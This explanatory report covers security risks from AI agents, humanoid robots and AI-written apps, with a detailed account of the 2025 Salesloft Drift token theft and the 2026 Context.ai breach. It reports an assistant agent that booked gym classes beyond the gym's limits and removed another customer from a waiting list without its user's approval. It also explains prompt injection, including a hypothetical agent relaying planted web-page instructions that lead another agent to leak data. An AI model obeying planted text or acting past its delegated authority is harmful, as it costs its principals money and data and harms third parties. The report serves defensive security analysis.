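# Security Risks from the Spread of AI Agents, Humanoid Robots and AI Apps

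## What agents, robots and AI apps are, and the three security questions they raise

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and takes actions, such as sending email or running code, to reach a goal someone has set. AI models now also control humanoid robots, work inside phone and web apps, and write much of the code that new apps run on. Companies and households are adopting these technologies faster than they keep track of them. A firm may not know how many agents its staff have set up, who is responsible for each one, or which files and accounts it can reach, and few organisations measure how exposed they are, according to Fortune (2026). Security specialists use the term *agent sprawl* for a build-up of agents that nobody lists, owns or reviews. They worry about familiar harms, such as stolen data and misdirected payments, but disagree about whether the causes are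 equally familiar.

### Agents, AI apps and humanoid robots

An agent and a chatbot can run on the same model. The chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an agent, an ordinary program connects the model to tools such as a mailbox or a database. The program sends the model a block of text containing the goal, any relevant material and a list of the tools. The model returns a request to use one of them, such as searching the mailbox for a name. The program runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists memory and planning among an agent's usual components. It also says that some agents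 can start other agents to handle parts of a job.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a personal assistant agent in Australia that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had approved neither action, and the agent could not put the other customer back on the list.

The term *AI app* covers two things that people often confuse. Some apps have an AI model inside them, like a phone app that identifies a plant from a photograph. Others may contain no model but have code written mostly by one, like a membership site that the treasurer of a tennis club describes to a coding assistant and then publishes. The plant app raises concerns about what the model does with the material users send, while the membership site may run on code that nobody has read, including the lines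 that determine who can open the list of members.

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, and a typical one might carry crates from a shelf to a conveyor in a warehouse. AI models increasingly run these machines. Most of the robots also connect to a network to get software updates from their maker and exchange data with its cloud service (computers that the maker runs elsewhere). All the robots that share one maker's software and cloud service form a *fleet*, and a flaw in one is probably present in the rest. A compromised robot can cause physical injury, for example by falling on someone, as well as the loss of money or data that a compromised agent can cause.

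### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online kitchenware shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer emails to say that a £40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent has to read the email in the shop's mailbox, look up the order in the shop's database and issue the refund through another company's payment service.

Before the mail service releases any messages, it has to establish whose account the request comes from. The agent needs its own account, just as a human employee would. This account is called a *non-human identity* because software uses it instead of a person. *Authentication* is the check that a request really comes from the party it names. People authenticate with a password or a fingerprint. The agent's program presents a credential, very often an *access token*, which is a string of data that lets whoever holds it use a service within set limits,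 without a password. A hotel key card works similarly, opening certain doors until a certain hour for anyone who has it, including a thief. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tokens that never change, or that several agents share, are easier to steal and misuse.

The agent now has the email and needs the order. Once the database has confirmed which agent is asking, the shop must still decide what that agent may read, which is called *authorization*. The shop could let the agent read every order it has ever taken, with every customer's address, or only the orders that match the sender of the complaint. *Least privilege*, the rule that each party gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it, favours the narrower option. But broad access is easier to set up and never leaves the agent stuck halfway through a job. The Australian guidance notes that organisations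 often grant too much access at the design stage, and gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

The agent needs the shop's authority to pay the refund because the money belongs to the shop. The shop is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and passing on some of one's authority is called *delegation*. The agent may in turn delegate part of that authority to another agent, which makes matters much more complicated. The shop can limit the authority it delegates, for example by allowing refunds of up to £50 on orders from the past month.

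A careless shop would skip all this and give the agent the support manager's login. The payment service would then record that the manager had refunded the kettle. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, calls this impersonation. It recommends explicit delegation instead, so that the agent proves what it may do on the manager's behalf and remains distinguishable from her. TechRadar's *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* reports that Vinay Patel, chief security officer of the customer-service software company Zendesk, similarly wants the audit trail to identify both the human who authorised an action and the agent that carried it out.

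The shop will also need *revocation*, which means cancelling access granted earlier, if a token leaks or when it replaces the agent with another product. Credentials that expire when a job is complete end some of this access automatically. Patel points out that without expiry dates or regular reviews, agents can become long-lived routes into a company that are harder to govern than its human users.

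The Australian guidance includes a hypothetical case similar to the kettle shop. An organisation runs an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account details. It adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without properly checking what the component can access. The system checks permissions only once, at start-up, and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who takes over the component can therefore use account functions that should require a fresh check every time, and from there can reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Companies had trouble with unvetted suppliers, outdated permissions and poorly separated systems before they had agents, but here the agents connect the scheduling component to billing and refunds.

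*Oversight* of the kettle refund could happen at several points. A supervisor could approve it before the money moves, a monitoring system could interrupt the agent partway, or an accountant could check the log the next morning and try to recover a mistaken payment. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends all these kinds of controls and says designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions must wait for a human. But a supervisor who rereads every complaint and order is doing the work the agent was meant to do. TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has a Defense* (2026) raises this objection about agents in corporate security teams. An accountant checking the log can also miss an intruder who uses the agent's token, because the intruder's entries look like the agent's normal work.

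The email itself is a further hazard because it comes from a stranger and may contain a *prompt injection*. This is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if it were an instruction from its principal. The agent would present a valid token and issue a refund within its permissions, but the shop would still have paid out money it did not owe.

### Three questions for every case

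The refund turns on three questions, and they apply as well to any incident that involves an agent, a robot or an AI app.

1. Who is acting, and for whom? A full answer names the agent and its principal, and rests on something harder to fake than a name in a log.
2. What may it do? The answer has to cover the access that the agent actually has, which may be much wider than the access its owner had in mind.
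3. Who can see it and stop it? This takes a person or system that gets the information in time and has the power to act on it. A log that someone opens a month later meets only half of the requirement.

A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to another. The shop may know which agent issued a refund but have given that agent far too much access. Or it may have set sensible limits but have nobody on duty when the agent starts refunding every order in the database.

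*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) covers much the same topics. In this draft, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose security guidelines many companies follow, asks industry how to identify, authenticate and authorize agents, how to handle authority delegated to them, and how to keep tamper-proof logs of what they do.

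The questions apply to other technologies with small changes. For the warehouse robot, they are who sent the command to walk, which cameras and networks the robot can use, and whether the person standing next to it can cut the power. The tennis club's site may have no agent acting on it, but its code still uses credentials to reach a database, and anyone who obtains those credentials may be able to do whatever the site can do.

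### Inherited risk or new risk

Organisations already have a discipline for such questions called *access management*, which covers issuing accounts and setting, reviewing and removing permissions. Security practitioners disagree about whether it is enough for agents.

One camp holds that existing security practices are enough, provided that organisations actually follow them. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Centric Consulting's *AI Agents Aren't Creating Security Problems, They're Revealing Them* explains that this access became so wide because managers copy permissions from one employee to the next, people keep their old access when they change roles, and nobody reviews files that were shared "temporarily". Sensitive documents stayed safe mainly because they were tedious to find,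 and an agent finds them at once. Existing defences still apply to unpredictable agents, because an agent can do damage only by acting on computers, cloud services and identity systems, and TechSpective stresses that defenders already watch all of these. South likewise regards an agent that calls an outside service as a client application, to which the established principles of authentication and authorization apply. He finds that OAuth, the common standard for issuing access tokens, works well when the agent and its tools sit inside one organisation. On this view, a separate class of AI security products would mostly add clutter, and SecurityWeek reports a preference among industry leaders for treating AI as one more identity to manage. This camp concludes that companies know how to do the necessary work but have put it off, and that talk of an unprecedented threat gives them a reason to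 delay it further.

The opposing camp argues that access management relies on assumptions that may not hold for agents. Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, and a click on a button clearly records what a user wanted. An agent, as South also argues, has to work out its instructions from material such as a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, and so has to interpret how much authority its user meant to give. A permission check can establish that the agent may issue refunds, but not whether the shop intended a particular refund. Least privilege is also hard to apply, because it requires someone to list in advance what a task needs. Booth and colleagues leave open how to apply it when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent can't finish its task, and if they are too broad, they no longer provide the intended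 protection. The problem is harder when agents work together. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* describes a hypothetical research agent that reads a malicious web page and passes the planted instructions to a trusted financial agent, which then discloses data. Both agents may have stayed within their permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that TechRadar quotes, concludes that access management designed for people and static applications "can't keep up". If that is right, an organisation could be harmed even when it follows all its own rules.

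Few people hold either position without qualification. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarizes more than 80 substantive replies to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one, but the replies also treated agents as categorically different from traditional software. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, reports the same combination. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring novel threats and that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting. Some respondents have a commercial interest in the answer. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several are promoting their own approach to agent identity as the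 one others should build on, and that the firm whose design became the standard would gain a lasting advantage.

The camps disagree about whether the harm would still have happened if the organisation had given its agent a separate account, narrow permissions, short-lived tokens and a log that somebody read. If a thief empties the kettle shop's account with a token that should have expired a year ago, these controls would probably have prevented the theft, which supports those who see inherited risk. If a planted sentence in a complaint leads a properly restricted agent to pay a stranger, the harm seems to have happened despite the controls. Even then, a defender of existing methods could reply that the refund limit kept that payment to £50, and an opponent could ask how many such emails the stranger sent.

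## How many agents, robots and apps are expected

The kettle shop's owner could keep its one agent's permissions on a sheet of paper. That would not work for a company with a hundred thousand agents, so it matters whether companies will really have that many. IDC and Gartner, two large market research firms, both forecast very fast growth, but their figures for 2025 are so far apart that the firms almost certainly counted different things.

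### Two forecasts for agents

IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) projects more than 1 billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times the 2025 number, and expects them to take more than 217 billion actions a day. These figures imply that there were about 25 million agents in 2025 and that the total would have to multiply by about 2.5 each year. The average agent would take about 217 actions a day in 2029, or one every six or seven minutes around the clock.

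IDC has since extended this forecast to 2030 without changing it much. In a later Chinese-language article, IDC puts the total at 28.6 million in 2025 and 2.216 billion in 2030. Its estimate for 2026 is 79.4 million, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*. At a constant yearly growth rate from 2026 to 2030, the total would reach about 960 million in 2029, close to the original forecast of one billion. TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) puts the number of active agents in China at 4.95 million in 2026, about 6% of IDC's world total for that year.

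IDC expects the agents' workload to grow much faster than their number, from 44 billion tasks in 2025 to 415 trillion in 2030. That is about four tasks a day for each agent in 2025 and more than 500 in 2030. If this is even roughly right, companies will have far more agent logs to review, even if they add no agents. But the workload figures look less reliable than the agent counts. IDC also estimates how many tokens (here words or pieces of words, not access tokens) the agents' models process. Its 2025 estimate comes to about 11 tokens per task, too few even to describe most tasks. It also gives an annual growth rate of 3,418% for tokens, but its own start and end figures imply about 4,900%.

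In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 an average company in the Global Fortune 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue, will have over 150,000 agents in use, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Across 500 companies, that means at most 7,500 agents in 2025 and at least 75 million in 2028, a ten-thousandfold increase in three years, with the total multiplying by about 21 each year. *Gartner sees untamed growth in agentic AI* (2026), an interview with Gartner analyst Max Goss, describes the 150,000 as a ballpark figure from several surveys and other Gartner data.

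The two forecasts are compatible for 2028 but hard to reconcile for 2025. IDC's growth path leads to roughly 400 million agents worldwide in 2028, and Gartner's 75 million would be a little under a fifth of them, a believable share for 500 giant companies. But if both firms counted agents the same way, the world's largest companies had only one in every 3,300 agents worldwide in 2025, which is very hard to believe.

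Definitions probably explain most of this. IDC includes *in-application agents*, which are built into software a company already uses, such as a sales database, and which IDC considers the most common kind today. A company that switches on such a feature could add many agents to IDC's total without thinking it had deployed any. Gartner's announcement does not define an agent. A figure below 15 would fit a count of agents set up as formal projects, while 150,000 would fit a count that also includes the small helpers employees make for themselves, since a company with 150,000 staff would need only one each. Gartner also advises companies to set rules on who may create and share agents and to search for those made with unapproved tools, which suggests that the larger figure includes agents made by employees. If this guess is right, part of the 21-fold annual growth comes from a change in what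 counts as an agent.

Neither announcement covers agents that start other agents. If one agent starts 20 helpers to search 20 databases and the helpers shut down after two minutes, a forecaster could count one agent or 21.

| Forecast | What it covers | Starting figure | Final figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, December 2025 | Active agents worldwide | About 25 million (2025) | Over 1 billion (2029) | About 2.5 times |
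| IDC, July 2026, in TMTPost | Active agents worldwide | 79.4 million (2026) | 2.216 billion (2030) | About 2.3 times |
| TechNode, September 2026 | Active agents in China | 4.95 million (2026) | 197 million (2030) | About 2.5 times |
| Gartner, April 2026 | Agents in use at 500 large companies | Under 7,500 (2025) | Over 75 million (2028) | About 21 times |

The mix of agents affects security as much as the total does. IDC distinguishes three other types: standalone products that work across several systems, agents that employees assemble with little or no code, and bespoke agents that developers write for one purpose. IDC (2026) asked about 1,000 organisations in March 2026 which types they planned to use that year, and each type received about a quarter of the answers. By 2030 the firm expects employee-assembled agents to be the most numerous. Perilli (2026), in *Preparing for the Agent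 Economy*, a set of IDC slides, likewise predicts that these and standalone agents will dominate. Developers have to choose a bespoke agent's credentials, but an accounts clerk who assembles an agent may never have heard of least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs. Unless the platform sets limits, the agent may get all the access the clerk has.

### Measured use in 2026

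Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for tracking agents from Microsoft and other suppliers, since its launch in May. That is almost two-thirds as many agents as IDC estimates were active worldwide in 2026, although the figures are not directly comparable because registered agents are not necessarily active. Either IDC's estimate is too low or a large share of the registered agents seldom run. A thief can use an idle agent's credentials if they still work.

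Company surveys suggest that agents are common but that most firms do not yet depend on them. According to IDC (2026), 50% of organisations run agents in several business areas and another 27% in at least one. A Gartner survey found that only 22% had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. These findings are compatible because a firm can run agents in several departments without considering the result a success. *The five layers AI-first is rewriting* (Gibson, 2026) reports a newer IDC prediction that the share of enterprises running most of their business processes "AI-first" will rise from 13% in 2026 to 60% in 2029.

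The word "agent" also covers very different degrees of independence. In May and June, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software at organisations with at least 250 employees. Three-quarters were trying out, introducing or already using some form of agent, but only 15% were even considering fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defines as needing no human oversight.

In April 2026 Gartner stated that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for AI agents, meaning the rules and responsibilities for managing them. The figure appears to come from the 2025 survey, in which 13% *strongly agreed* that they had the right governance structures. Respondents who agreed less firmly fall outside the 13%, so the other 87% did not necessarily consider their governance inadequate. The answers also date from before most of the growth in Gartner's forecast.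 A better-worded question today could produce a higher figure, because companies have had time to prepare, or a lower one, because they have more agents to manage. The same survey found that 74% regarded agents as a new way for attackers to get into their organisation.

### Apps with agents inside them

Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. IDC similarly expects agents to enhance over 40% of such applications by 2027. Adding agents to these apps creates a security problem because companies already trust the apps and keep data in them. A firm may have approved its expenses software years ago, when it could only store and add up receipts. An update that lets an agent approve claims calls for a new review, but the firm's purchasing process may not trigger one because nobody has bought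 anything.

These percentages do not cover the other kind of AI app, whose code a model wrote. Such apps are harder to count than business software because people can publish them without going through a supplier or an app store, as the treasurer can with the tennis club's membership site. A visitor to that site also could not tell from its pages whether a programmer or a coding assistant wrote it. A company that wants to know how many such apps its staff have made therefore has to ask them or search its own network and cloud accounts.

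### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are still rare. Manufacturers shipped just over 13,000 in 2025, according to a count by the research firm Omdia reported in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). They passed that total in the first six months of 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipments in that period, almost four times as many as a year earlier, while TechNode reports about 19,100, up from roughly 5,100. The two counts differ by 15%, which is small for such a young market.

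The two counts differ much more on how the robots are used. Counterpoint puts over 60% of shipments in two groups: entertainment and performance, and research and the production of training data for robots. Service and guidance roles take about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. The categories may overlap, since a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance at an opening is both entertainment and commerce. Chan's article supports Counterpoint's lower estimate of practical use, quoting Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who considers most humanoids "performative rather than functional" and unable to cope with messy surroundings.

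The usage figures suggest that humanoids are not yet working unsupervised in large numbers of homes, but robots in entertainment and research still raise security questions. A robot that performs at a different venue each week works among crowds and may pass between several operators, so someone has to withdraw each operator's access when the next takes over. A university robot may be on the same network as the laboratory's data.

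Counterpoint expects over 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, while TechNode reports a projection of 60,000, rising to 500,000 by 2030. That rise is about 70% a year, much slower than the growth so far in 2026. At that steady rate, makers would ship around 1.1 million humanoids from 2026 to 2030, or one for every 2,000 agents in IDC's forecast for 2030. Omdia forecasts that annual shipments could pass 1 million by the early 2030s, though Chan describes these as "advanced robots", which may be a broader category.

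Forecasts beyond that mostly cover prices and market size, not numbers of robots. Chan reports that the bank Morgan Stanley estimates the average price of a Chinese humanoid could fall from $46,000 in 2025 to about $21,000 by 2050, and forecasts a $5 trillion market for humanoids. Neither estimate gives the number of robots in use in 2035 or 2050. A market estimate may include repairs and software, and cheap robots sell in large numbers only if they can do useful work. Chan also quotes Chibo Tang of the investment firm Gobi Partners, who argues that limited uses are holding back demand and therefore mass production. The Chinese government warned in 2025 of a possible bubble.

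The market's concentration is better established than its future size. In both counts, two Chinese makers, AgiBot and Unitree, accounted for about three-quarters of shipments in the first half of 2026. TechNode reports that Chinese manufacturers as a whole accounted for more than 97%. A serious flaw in either company's robots could affect thousands of machines sold in that half-year alone, which would be a problem even if humanoids never became common.

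### Reasons to doubt the forecasts

The forecasters sell research and advice to the industry whose growth they predict. In a December 2025 article, IDC told technology providers that "the time to act is now" and advised them on how to design and price products for agents. It issued the September 2026 version of its forecast jointly with Inspur, which makes AI servers, according to TMTPost's *IDC：智能体重塑算力基础设施*. The July version uses daily active agents, a measure that the founder of the Chinese AI company Baidu had proposed. In its announcement about 150,000 agents, Gartner recommended a category of security tools and referred its clients to further research.

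Gartner and IDC also publish predictions that are unfavorable to the industry. Gartner (2025) warned that the supply of agent products exceeded demand and that a market correction was coming. Gartner (2026) predicted in July that agents would outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, but that fewer than 40% of salespeople would say agents had made them more productive. IDC expects 42% of the world's largest companies to have "rationalized" their agents and apps by 2028, which usually means merging some and dropping others.

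Gartner also expects companies to cancel over 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls, according to Digitalisation World's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will Be cancelled*. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma attributes most current projects to hype. Cancellations on that scale would only delay the forecast growth. If they removed 40% of IDC's billion agents, the remaining 600 million would grow back to a billion in about seven months at 2.5-fold annual growth. Cancelled projects can also add to the security problem if nobody revokes their agents' access.

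The number of agents may also be a poor measure of what they do. For *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at companies that use agents heavily. Kim Basile, chief information officer of the technology services company Kyndryl, said that in the first year "we were all about counting agents" and that the count had not given her an accurate picture. The software company Salesforce reduced its agents from hundreds to a few that it believed would bring specific benefits. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan uses agents in only about ten areas, but in six months they processed roughly $500 million in invoices for a single product line.

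The number of agents is also a poor measure of risk. A thousand agents that each summarise one employee's meeting notes could well be less dangerous than one agent that handles Freeport-McMoRan's invoices. How much harm an agent can do depends on the money and data it can reach, whether strangers can send it text, and whether anyone can undo its actions. None of the forecasts measures these things. IDC's count of actions is not much better, because looking up a delivery date and deleting a database each count as one action.

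Forecasts of the harm have similar weaknesses. IDC predicts that by 2030, 15% of China's 500 largest companies will suffer prominent disruptions because they failed to control their agents, leading to lawsuits, large fines and the dismissal of chief information officers. The forecast may be right, but companies have used agents for only a few years, which is little evidence for such a precise figure.

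### If the forecasts are ten times too high

If every forecast were ten times too high, IDC's total for 2029 would fall to 100 million agents, only four times the 2025 number and twice the number Microsoft's customers have already registered. The average giant company in Gartner's forecast would have 15,000 agents in 2028, still a thousand times as many as in 2025. Makers would ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2030, about as many as Counterpoint expects for 2026.

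The basic precautions would still be necessary, because even the kettle shop needs them for its single agent. A flaw in a robot fleet would also still be dangerous, given the number of machines already in use.

Companies would also still need an inventory of their agents. Neither Basile nor Andy White, who oversees Salesforce's internal use of its own products, knows how many workflows at their companies involve agents, even though both companies are enthusiastic early users with plenty of technical staff. If a company with 15,000 agents lost track of 1% of them, nobody would be responsible for 150 agents. The company would also have to decide which agents may exchange data or instructions. Fifteen agents form 105 possible pairs, while 15,000 form about 112 million. Most pairs would have no reason to communicate, but the company would need general rules to block them because nobody could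 consider each pair.

The case for automated oversight depends more on how many agents a company has. A company with 15 agents can list them in a spreadsheet and have a manager approve every payment. With 15,000 agents, each as busy as IDC expects for 2029, it would have about 3 million actions a day to watch. Even if Gartner's forecast is cut tenfold, it would need software to pick out the few actions that deserve a person's attention. A company that stays in the dozens of agents has much less reason to buy such software, and would probably do better to spend the money on limiting what its agents can access.

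## Stolen credentials of a sales chat agent: the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

In August 2025 a thief used access tokens held by Drift, a chat agent that answers visitors on company websites, to copy business records from hundreds of companies. Drift's maker, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Drift connects to its customers' other systems, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets. The thief stole the tokens and used them directly, without needing to trick the agent or tamper with its AI model. The case therefore supports the view that agents mostly inherit old risks.

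### From a code account to customers' records

The intrusion began months before the thefts. According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder entered the company's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated for Salesloft, dates the first activity to 22 March. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connected systems. In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's published summary does not explain it either.

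The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thief exported large amounts of data, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Google's analysts think the thief mainly wanted these credentials.

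One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the theft. The thief first logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days they counted records, studied how the support team handled cases and looked up how much data they could request. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. They then deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. The cases contained contact details and correspondence, and some customers had pasted in passwords or keys while asking for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the text, replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

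The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and Cloudflare also speaks of "hundreds". The Hacker News reports that only 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach had affected them. Google's figure may include organisations that lost nothing, while the count of 22 omits any affected companies that had not said so publicly.

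Salesloft detected what it called "a security issue" on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began, but did not say what had alerted it. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce the same day. By then the thief had already copied Cloudflare's data, and Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August, six days after the copying.

The first round of revocation also missed some tokens. Salesloft initially told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to get into a very small number of Google accounts, and it revoked those tokens. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Customers who managed their own keys for connecting Drift to other companies' software had to cancel each key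 in that software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Salesforce restored its connection to Salesloft's main product but kept Drift disabled.

### Why one theft reached so many companies

The thief did not have to break into hundreds of companies, because of the way such connections normally work.

1. **The customer grants a token.** An administrator clicks a button in Drift, logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection. Salesforce gives Drift an access token and a *refresh token*, which Drift can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The connection can then last for years without another login.
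2. **The vendor stores the tokens of all its customers.** Drift may need to look up a website visitor at three in the morning, when no administrator is available to log in. It therefore keeps the tokens where its own software can reach them, and an intruder who gets that far can take the tokens of every customer.
3. **A token works for whoever holds it.** Salesforce checked that the token was valid, and it was.
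4. **The customer's logs show an approved integration.** The thief's requests appeared under the account that the customer had set up for Drift.

The answers to the three questions about identity, permissions and oversight were therefore poor. An employee who checked who was reading the support cases would have seen the name of an approved supplier. Drift had permission to read the text of those cases, although Cloudflare used Drift only to let website visitors get in touch. Cloudflare noticed nothing during the four and a half days between the first login and the copying.

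None of the four steps requires AI. A calendar tool or newsletter service with the same access as Drift would have exposed its customers in the same way. Patch Day Alert's *The Vercel breach is the Heroku/Travis CI playbook* describes an earlier case. In April 2022, thieves stole the tokens that two programming tools, Heroku and Travis CI, held for their users, and used them to download private code from dozens of organisations.

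Agents can still make the problem worse. An agent is more useful when it can reach more systems, so customers have a reason to give it more access. Each additional supplier also stores another set of tokens. If every supplier independently had a 1% chance of having its tokens stolen in a given year, a company with 10 suppliers would have about a 10% chance of at least one theft, and a company with 100 would have a 63% chance. Agents that Salesforce builds into its own software would not add to this risk, because no outside company has to hold a token for them.

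More agents would also make the logs harder to interpret. A sudden export of every support case looks odd if it comes from a simple program that adds one contact for each website visitor. But an agent that decides what to look up might have a legitimate reason to read thousands of cases on a Sunday, the day the thief chose at Cloudflare.

### Why non-human identities are hard to control

Drift's account in Salesforce was a non-human identity, and most companies have far more of these than staff. A sales manager may need only one work account, but the tool that reads her calendar, the program that backs up her files and the servers that run both each need their own. CyberArk, which sells software for securing such accounts, reported in 2025 that non-human identities outnumbered people by 82 to 1. Entro Security, which sells tools for finding and managing them, put the ratio at 144 to 1 in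 the same year. Both companies benefit if the number sounds alarming. The ratios probably differ partly because the companies counted different things, since a server that exists for ten minutes may have its own identity.

AI agents probably account for only a small part of these totals. At 82 non-human identities per employee, a company with 150,000 staff would have 12.3 million. If it also had the 150,000 agents that Gartner forecasts for a very large company in 2028, and each agent used ten credentials, they would add 1.5 million, or about 12%. Most of the backlog would exist without agents, although an agent's credentials may give access to more than a backup program's do.

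Many non-human identities have no clear owner because companies don't routinely assign one. When an employee leaves, the personnel department tells the IT team, which closes the account, but nobody sends such a message about a chat agent. The manager who connected it may have changed jobs, and her successor may be afraid to delete a credential without knowing its purpose. Expiry dates are also unpopular because a token that expires on a Saturday could leave the website without chat until Monday.

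Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone, does not stop a thief who already has the token. The service issues the token after a person logs in so that the software won't have to log in again, and the thief can use it to skip the login too. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI service tokens that malware collects from infected computers. The token may keep working even after the password is changed. Wes (2026), in *The account stealing your data may not be human*, compares such a token to a contractor's badge that stays active after the company has closed the visible door.

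### What the remedies would have changed

**Short-lived access tokens** alone would have made little difference, because the thief also took the refresh tokens used to renew them. Those must also expire or change. Each week, Cloudflare now replaces the secrets of the services connected to its Salesforce account. A weekly replacement on a random day would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the thief's first login and the copying of the cases. But a thief who expected it could have copied the cases on the first evening, and one who still had access to Drift's store could have taken the new secret too. Frequent replacement is only practical if software does it, and each replacement could break the connection.

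**Bound tokens** work only on the machine that received them. That machine signs its requests with a private key that it never sends to anyone, and the service refuses the token if the signature is missing or wrong. If Drift's tokens had been bound, a copied list of them would have been useless on the thief's own computers. This protection could still have failed, because the thief had been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have taken the keys or sent the requests from there. Binding would also require Salesforce to check the signatures and Drift to manage keys on all its servers. Some proposed standards for agent identity rely on similar keys.

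An easier method is to accept a token only from the supplier's known network addresses. During the investigation, Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses and that they should treat anything else as suspect. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account from two addresses that Salesloft identified as malicious. An address restriction would probably have stopped them, at least until they found a way to work through Drift's own servers. Someone has to update the list whenever the supplier moves its servers, or the agent stops working, but that seems little work for the protection it gives.

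**An inventory** of integrations speeds up the response to a breach, though it would not have prevented this one. Elastic, a software company, received no warning that it was a victim, but it knew that it used Drift, so it checked its systems after the public announcement and found one exposed email account. An inventory takes staff time and goes out of date whenever someone connects a new tool. Software can do part of the work, and SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) reports that Microsoft has improved its tools for listing connected apps, scoring their risk and spotting unusual behaviour.

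**Narrower grants** would have reduced what the thief could copy. As a rough comparison, Drift's email tokens opened only the mailboxes that a customer had specifically connected, and Google says the thief could not have reached any others at the same company. The Salesforce token opened Cloudflare's whole collection of support cases. If Drift had been able to create new contacts but not read old cases, the thief would have found few passwords. Narrower grants also make an agent less capable, since a chat agent that cannot read cases cannot tell a visitor how far their complaint has got. Some suppliers may not offer such fine choices.

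### Context.ai, Klue and the thefts of 2026

A similar breach in 2026 involved a product that was more clearly an AI agent. In June 2025, Context.ai had launched an office suite whose agents could build documents and act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that an intruder got into the company's cloud environment in March and probably took some users' tokens. One token belonged to an employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings apparently permitted this.

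According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over the employee's Google account and used it to reach internal systems. There they read settings that customers had not marked as sensitive, which can include keys and database passwords. Context.ai had closed the affected environment and informed one customer, and in March it believed that it had stopped the incident. However, closing a supplier's servers does not by itself cancel tokens issued by Google. Context.ai learned about the stolen tokens in April, partly from information supplied by Vercel. Vercel estimated that the compromise could affect hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations, and it did not close the incident until 16 October.

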